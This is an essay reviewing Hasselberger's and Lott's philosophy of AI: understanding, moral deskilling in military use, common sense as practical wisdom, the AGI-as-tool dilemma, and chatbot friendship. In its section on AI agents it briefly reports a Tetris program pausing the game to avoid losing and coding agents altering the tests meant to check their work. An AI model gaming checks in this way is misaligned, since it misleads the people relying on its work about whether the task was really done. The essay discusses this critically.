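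There is less direct evidence on reading. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) collected answers from people and GPT models to short stories about deception, irony and misunderstanding. More than 3,800 people then tried to tell the two apart. On a scale where zero means guessing, people asked to pick out the human answer scored 1.10 against GPT-4 and 0.27 against GPT-5. GPT-5's answers still stood out largely because of their punctuation and lack of typing errors. The study tested whether people could tell the answers apart, not whether the answers were right. Still, a system with pitiful comprehension would have been easier to detect.

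Hasselberger's main claim does not depend on these scores. He wrote that understanding love or betrayal is not a matter of performing a task correctly, so a machine could pass every test and still not understand. But he had also used the failures of machines as evidence. He thought Goostman needed its tricks partly because conversation draws on concepts that matter to living beings. Today's models hold conversations without dodging, and he would hardly say that they have started to care about anything. The most likely explanation is that they learned from a vast amount of writing by people who did care. If so, a machine can talk well about betrayal without being able to suffer it. Hasselberger can still hold that such a machine doesn't understand betrayal, but he needs an argument that doesn't rely on flaws in its conversation.

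### Handing over judgment

Larson feared that exaggerated claims for AI harmed science by drawing money towards huge data projects and away from scientists with ideas. Hasselberger thought the more serious danger was that people were handing power to narrow systems, each built for one kind of task. In The New Atlantis he gave examples from courtrooms, hospitals, retirement homes, intelligence agencies and children's toys. People trust these systems because they seem more accurate and fairer than humans, although the systems lack common sense and do not understand human motives.

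He treated two different dangers as one. A system that doesn't understand people may make bad decisions about them, but that should happen less as the systems improve. People may also lose the habit of deciding for themselves, and better systems could make that worse because people would have less reason to overrule them.

In *Will Algorithms Win Medals of Honor?* (2024), Hasselberger examined this second danger in the case of war. He was mainly interested in what AI would do to soldiers and their commanders, whereas most writing on military AI is about whether the weapons would be lawful or accurate. He argued that heavy use of AI may remove the conditions in which people develop and exercise courage, deep loyalty, and practical wisdom, and he asked what "technocratic" vices it might encourage instead. The argument relies on Aristotle's view that people become brave by doing brave things.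 If that is right, an officer who only approves targets that a program has selected gets little practice in courage, and perhaps not much in judgment.

A story from Afghanistan shows the kind of judgment at stake. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, was in a sniper team near the Pakistani border in 2004 when a girl of five or six came past with some goats. She was scouting for the Taliban, which made her a lawful target. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her or needed to explain why not. Hovd (2023) retells the story in *Tools of war and virtue*, in a discussion of "moral deskilling", the loss of moral skills when machines take over the work that used to train them. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, who introduced the idea, had warned that soldiers far from the fighting may never acquire such skills.

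Hovd was answering Vallor, a year before Hasselberger's article appeared, but the objection applies to both. Vallor's warning makes sense only if military virtue is a special kind of virtue that people can learn nowhere but in war. Hovd finds this implausible, because few modern soldiers see enough combat to form habits of character there. And if only combat could teach people to judge a war, elected politicians would be in no position to oversee an army. Hovd's main example is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who landed between American troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre in Vietnam in 1968. Thompson had been a boy scout and was active in his church, and his family had spoken out against racism in Georgia, so he probably had much of his courage before he went to Vietnam.

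The example is a good objection to Vallor's strongest claim but a weaker one to a more moderate version, because Thompson had to see the massacre in order to act on it. From the air he could tell that the people on the ground were not fighting back. An operator with the same upbringing who saw only a list of approved targets might have had no occasion to draw on that upbringing. Hasselberger only needs to say that an army can be organised so that its members rarely have to exercise virtue, not that virtue comes only from war.

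Hovd disagrees with Hasselberger more deeply about where moral knowledge should be. Hovd thinks military virtues depend on the institution around the soldier, much as a basketball player's skill depends on the rules of the game. On this view, moving knowledge from soldiers' heads into the design of equipment and procedures is mostly harmless, as long as the institution as a whole retains it. Hasselberger's 2019 article implies the opposite, since soldiers who follow a well-designed procedure may do the right thing without understanding why it is right. Hovd's view seems adequate for situations the designers foresaw, but My Lai was not one of them. The intelligence was wrong, soldiers were killing civilians, and it took a person who understood what he was seeing to try to stop them.

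Hasselberger's last concern in the article was how the public would see such an army. Citizens tend to regard soldiers as fellow citizens who take risks for the common good. He thought people might come to see the military as an extension of technocratic power rather than a civic institution as AI took over more of the work.

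## What do he and Micah Lott say a machine with human-level intelligence would be?

In his New Atlantis essay, Hasselberger treated common sense as mainly the ability to see what is relevant. He developed the idea with Micah Lott, a philosopher at Boston College, in *Where lies the grail?* (2023). They observed that many people regard human-level intelligence as the Holy Grail of AI research, but few say clearly what it is. They asked what a machine would have to be able to do for its practical intelligence to match a person's. They took no stand on whether anyone could build such a machine, and they did not require it to work like a brain, since a program might recognise faces by a method quite unlike human vision.

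### Why more skills are not enough

One common answer is that a machine reaches human level when it can do enough different things as well as a person can. Hasselberger and Lott call this the Swiss Army knife model, because the machine would have a separate tool for each job. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines human-level AI in roughly this way, as AI that equals a typical person's intellectual performance in every domain of practical importance. In 2023 Microsoft researchers cited the breadth of GPT-4's abilities when they called it a significant step towards AGI.

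The model explains why nobody thought Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, was as intelligent as Kasparov, who could also write a book or make a sandwich. But it doesn't explain how a person decides which ability to use. When a stranger on a busy street asks for directions, you have to judge whether to stop and which of your skills the situation requires. Hasselberger and Lott argue that this judgment can't be one more tool in the knife, because something would then have to choose that tool too. Their reasoning resembles Ryle's regress, which Hasselberger had used in his work on action.

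The AI researcher Murray Shanahan had pointed out that a "multi-specialist" gets stuck when a problem falls outside its specialities. He thought general intelligence also needed common sense and creativity. Hasselberger and Lott agreed but found those words almost as vague as "intelligence", so they looked closely at how people do ordinary things, such as making an omelette.

### The cook in the burning house

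They picked out four features of intelligent action, drawing partly on Anscombe. Someone who makes an omelette intelligently knows that she is making one, though she may not know that she is using her flatmate's last eggs. She chooses means that work and suit the circumstances. Selling her wedding ring to buy eggs would work, but it would be foolish. She can tell roughly how the cooking is going, and couldn't control it otherwise. She also has some idea why she is making the omelette.

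Choosing means is more complicated when the goal is vague. Someone who wants to lock a door knows in advance exactly what success would be. Someone who wants to host a good party has to work out what would make this party good for these guests, and doing that well is part of hosting intelligently. Hasselberger and Lott think Shanahan's account of creativity overlooks this. Shanahan's example is a crow that bent a wire in a new way to get food. The crow was creative about means, but people are also creative about their goals.

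They describe two cooks to explain what it is to know why. One makes omelette after omelette with no idea what they are for. The other knows that omelettes are tasty and nourishing but keeps cooking while the fire alarm sounds and his house burns down. His omelette may be excellent, but he is behaving very foolishly.

The cook in the burning house is good at what Hasselberger and Lott call efficient task-completion, which is producing the result that defines success in a narrow activity, judged apart from everything else. He lacks intelligent engagement in activity, which is deciding well when, where, how and why to do something, given the situation and the other things one might do. They compare him to AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, which would keep playing superhuman Go while its data centre burned down.

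A person's situation, in their sense, includes her surroundings and the long-term activities that make up her life. A woman at a dinner party who says "I'm teaching kindergarten" isn't teaching at that moment, but teaching is one of these activities. When a man sees that this is a good time for a walk with his grandmother, he has a tacit sense of the weather and of how the walk fits with such activities. Hasselberger and Lott call the ability to take all this in, usually without deliberating, "holistic practical awareness".

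Engineers have a related worry about the "long tail" of rare events, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand in front of a self-driving car. Hasselberger and Lott say their point is more fundamental. Learning to cope with the officer makes the car better at completing the drive, but doesn't give it a sensible person's ability to see when the drive is no longer worth making.

Hasselberger and Lott also conclude from the example of the cook that common sense includes judgments of value, and so does not differ in kind from practical wisdom. They quote Samuel Taylor Coleridge: "Common sense in an uncommon degree is what the world calls wisdom." Shanahan describes common sense as a grasp of "everyday physics" and "everyday psychology", which lets people predict what will happen. But the cook may predict that the house will burn down and still not see that this matters more than the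 omelette. If Hasselberger and Lott are right, researchers who want human-level AI should try to build wise machines.

Common sense and wisdom may be further apart than Hasselberger and Lott suggest. By their account, a wise person has good aims, but a burglar with bad aims can still have enough common sense to leave a burning house. They could reply that the burglar judges badly about life as a whole, so his common sense is only partial. Even so, a lot of sensible conduct seems compatible with bad aims.

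### Testing the distinction on AI agents

The paper's main examples of machines are game-playing programs. Companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model can complete with 50% reliability, based on how long they take skilled people. That length was about an hour in March 2025 and has risen steeply since.

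An agent is unlikely to get through a long task by following one routine. It has to divide up the work, notice when an approach is failing and try another, which looks like judgment about when and how to do things. This is some evidence that today's systems are more than collections of separate skills. But someone else chose each task and decided it was worth doing, and the test defines success in advance. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the agent would notice that a task had become pointless or harmful halfway through.

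Evidence about cheating is more relevant to the question. Hasselberger and Lott mention a program meant to master the video game Tetris, which learned to pause the game to avoid losing. They wrote that it had not learned how to play in a way that expresses the point of playing. Coding agents sometimes do something similar when they alter the tests meant to check their work.

Frequent cheating is a good reason not to trust an agent, but it doesn't prove that the agent misunderstands the task. A student who copies answers usually knows what exams are for. Honest work doesn't prove good judgment either, since training could stop an agent from cheating without making it understand why cheating is wrong. A more direct test, modeled on the burning kitchen example, would be to give an agent an absorbing task, let something more important happen, and see whether it stops.

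### Can a machine have values?

Hasselberger and Lott conclude that current AI systems don't have values in the sense that people have them. A car that beeps until the driver fastens the seat belt operates in accordance with the value of safety, but it doesn't value anyone's safety. They don't think a chess program values winning either, even though it steers itself towards winning. The program feels nothing, and it also doesn't value things in relation to one another, as parts of a whole life, the way people do. Even the obsessive cook doesn't value omelettes in this sense, because he can't see how they compare with his house. They therefore think it misleading to describe value alignment as giving a machine the right values instead of the wrong ones.

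Engineers could accept all this without changing much of what they do. A seat-belt alarm saves lives whether or not the car cares about its passengers, and an AI system that reliably acted as a good person would act would solve most of the practical problem. The distinction is more useful as a warning that such a system may not be reliable. A car may beep at a heavy shopping bag on the passenger seat because it follows a rule about weight and buckles and has no concern for passengers.

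Hasselberger and Lott also think it would be a mistake to expect to build a machine with human-level intelligence first and add its values afterwards. Acting intelligently already involves treating some things as worth pursuing and others as harmful, so a machine without values would have no practical intelligence. The vast amount of text used to train a language model is full of human judgments about good and bad, so even the first stage of training is hardly neutral, although developers may seem to add values only later, when they adjust the model's behaviour.

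This conclusion still allows for a machine with bad values. Hasselberger and Lott say that practical intelligence presupposes "a certain range of intelligible values", and a burglar's values are intelligible. Bostrom has argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, even making as many paperclips as possible. Hasselberger and Lott would probably group his paperclip-maker with the obsessive cook and deny that it had human-level intelligence. But a machine with no sense of what matters could still be good enough at completing tasks to do enormous damage.

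### The AGI dilemma

The journal *Inquiry* accepted the pair's next paper, *Why AGI could not be (just) a tool*, in December 2024. According to the abstract on Universidade Católica Portuguesa's website, they argue that anyone who hopes to build AGI as a valuable tool faces a dilemma. A mere tool would lack capacities essential to human general intelligence, while a genuine AGI would be able to lead its own life, with its own purposes and an "integrated hierarchy of goals". Such an AGI could still be extremely helpful without being a mere tool, much as a doctor helps her patients without being their tool.

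Others have reached similar views for different reasons. In *AGI as Second Being*, Wang and Ji (2025) argue that a wide range of abilities without depth is only imitation. They say a system is truly intelligent only if it can generate new structures, coordinate them into reasons and sustain its identity over time, and that such a system would no longer be a mere tool. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, and that algorithms are not proper agents and won't become so.

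A system might, however, have general capability without having a life. It could run a company, draft its contracts and diagnose its employees' illnesses, but have no aims of its own and sit idle until someone gave it instructions. By Bostrom's definition it could have human-level intelligence, yet it would still be a tool. The 2023 paper suggests a reply. The system would constantly have to decide which skills to use and which considerations mattered most, and Hasselberger and Lott hold that people make such decisions in light of everything else in their lives. Without a life to inform its decisions, the system would only be a large collection of separate tools.

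But the life in question may not have to be the system's own. An executor can sensibly decide what a dead woman would have wanted in circumstances she never imagined, without adopting her purposes as his own. An AI might judge on its users' behalf in the same way. Hasselberger and Lott could answer that the executor learned to judge by living a life himself. The dilemma then depends on whether a machine could learn to judge from what people have written about their lives. If it could, developers might get the tool they want, even if philosophers might not call it AGI.

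### Friendship with a chatbot

Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, has an estimated 25 million users, and some of them call it a friend. Most scholars who disagree argue that no current AI can be a friend to its user, according to an abstract on PhilPeople. In *With Friends Like These*, Lott and Hasselberger (2025) accept that a chatbot doesn't care about anyone, and argue that the user can't be a friend to the chatbot either.

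In their account, friends care about each other, know and welcome that they are cared about, and share some part of their lives. Each cares about the other's good for its own sake. A vet who treats animals well but would harm them for more money does not care about them in this way.

This kind of care makes sense only if its object has a good of its own, which Lott and Hasselberger explain by comparing a car with a camel. Sand in the fuel line is bad for a car, and cyanide is bad for a camel. But nobody can understand what a car's parts are for without knowing that people want transport, so the car's "good" is only its fitness for human purposes. The camel has a good of its own because its heart and lungs serve its own life, and would do so even if nobody ever rode it. Lott and Hasselberger argue that a chatbot, like the car, has no good of its own.

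The contrast fits Lott's earlier interests. His 2012 paper *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?*, listed on PhilArchive, is about whether Darwinian biology undermines the view that virtue is a natural good in people, as deep roots are in oak trees.

Replika's users might object that they love the character they talk to, not the software. Lott and Hasselberger see some truth in this and invent a chatbot called Lamentbot to show how the two differ. Lamentbot plays a person in despair so that therapists can practise responding with compassion. The character is miserable when the software works properly, and a virus that made the character happy would be bad for the software.

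Lott and Hasselberger reply that the character is a tool too, because its makers gave it the traits that serve their customers. In 2023 Replika's maker, Luka, removed the chatbot's erotic role-play, and one user said it was "like losing a best friend". They think it makes sense for users to be upset about their loss, but not to worry that the chatbot has been hurt.

Being made for a purpose can't be the whole explanation. As they acknowledge, people may breed gentle dogs to be companions, and a dog can still fare well or badly. The dog differs because it is alive. Their case against the character has better support in a note, where they say that a fictional character's good is itself fictional. A reader can grieve for someone in a novel but can't do anything to help her.

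Weijers and Munn (2022) think friendship requires much less. In *Human-AI friendship*, they hold that two parties are friends if they wish each other well and their interactions are mostly rewarding. They don't require any particular feelings, partly because people with depersonalisation disorder may be unable to feel love for the friends they value. That is a good reason not to make emotion a condition of friendship, but the argument about the camel doesn't make it one either.

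Weijers and Munn also say that people wish rivers and ecosystems well for their own sake, and that someone who has lovingly restored a car may feel the same about the car. Lott and Hasselberger can reply that a collector who cares about a car's beauty or history is still serving the collector's own interest. Rivers are harder to dismiss, and Lott and Hasselberger admit that they have no full account of what has a good of its own. They leave open whether a society or a sculpture does. Weijers and Munn are less convincing about the chatbot's side of the friendship. They count users' positive ratings as rewarding for the chatbot, but a rating can change how software behaves without benefiting it.

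Being alive may not be the right test for whether a machine has a good of its own. In *ChatGPT Is Not Your Friend*, Helton (2026) similarly argues that a language model has only derivative interests, like a swimming pool, so nobody can care for it for its own sake. When a reader asked whether desires would be enough to give a model interests of its own, Helton suggested in the comments that desires require experience, which language models lack. If experience is what matters, a machine that could suffer might have a good of its own without being alive.

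Anthropic has said it is highly uncertain whether its Claude models have moral status. In 2025 it let some of them end abusive conversations, partly as a precaution for their welfare. Lott and Hasselberger direct their argument at users who understand what a chatbot is. It is harder to call such a user's concern for a chatbot confused when the chatbot's maker can't rule out that the concern is warranted, though the maker's uncertainty is not evidence that chatbots have a good of their own.

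Lott and Hasselberger conclude that the idea of a tool for friendship is contradictory, so there is no technological cure for loneliness. They allow that companion apps may benefit some people, and they don't criticise those who use them. But they worry about what the apps encourage, because friendship calls for patience, forgiveness and sacrifice for someone else's sake, while a companion that is "always there" for the customer needs nothing in return.

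Hasselberger and Lott call AI agents tools in their paper on friendship, which is about systems that exist now, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika. This is consistent with their argument that a true AGI couldn't be merely a tool, because that argument is about a machine that may never exist. A machine that led its own life would presumably have a good of its own, so a person could sensibly care about it for its own sake, but the two could be friends only if the machine also cared about the person.
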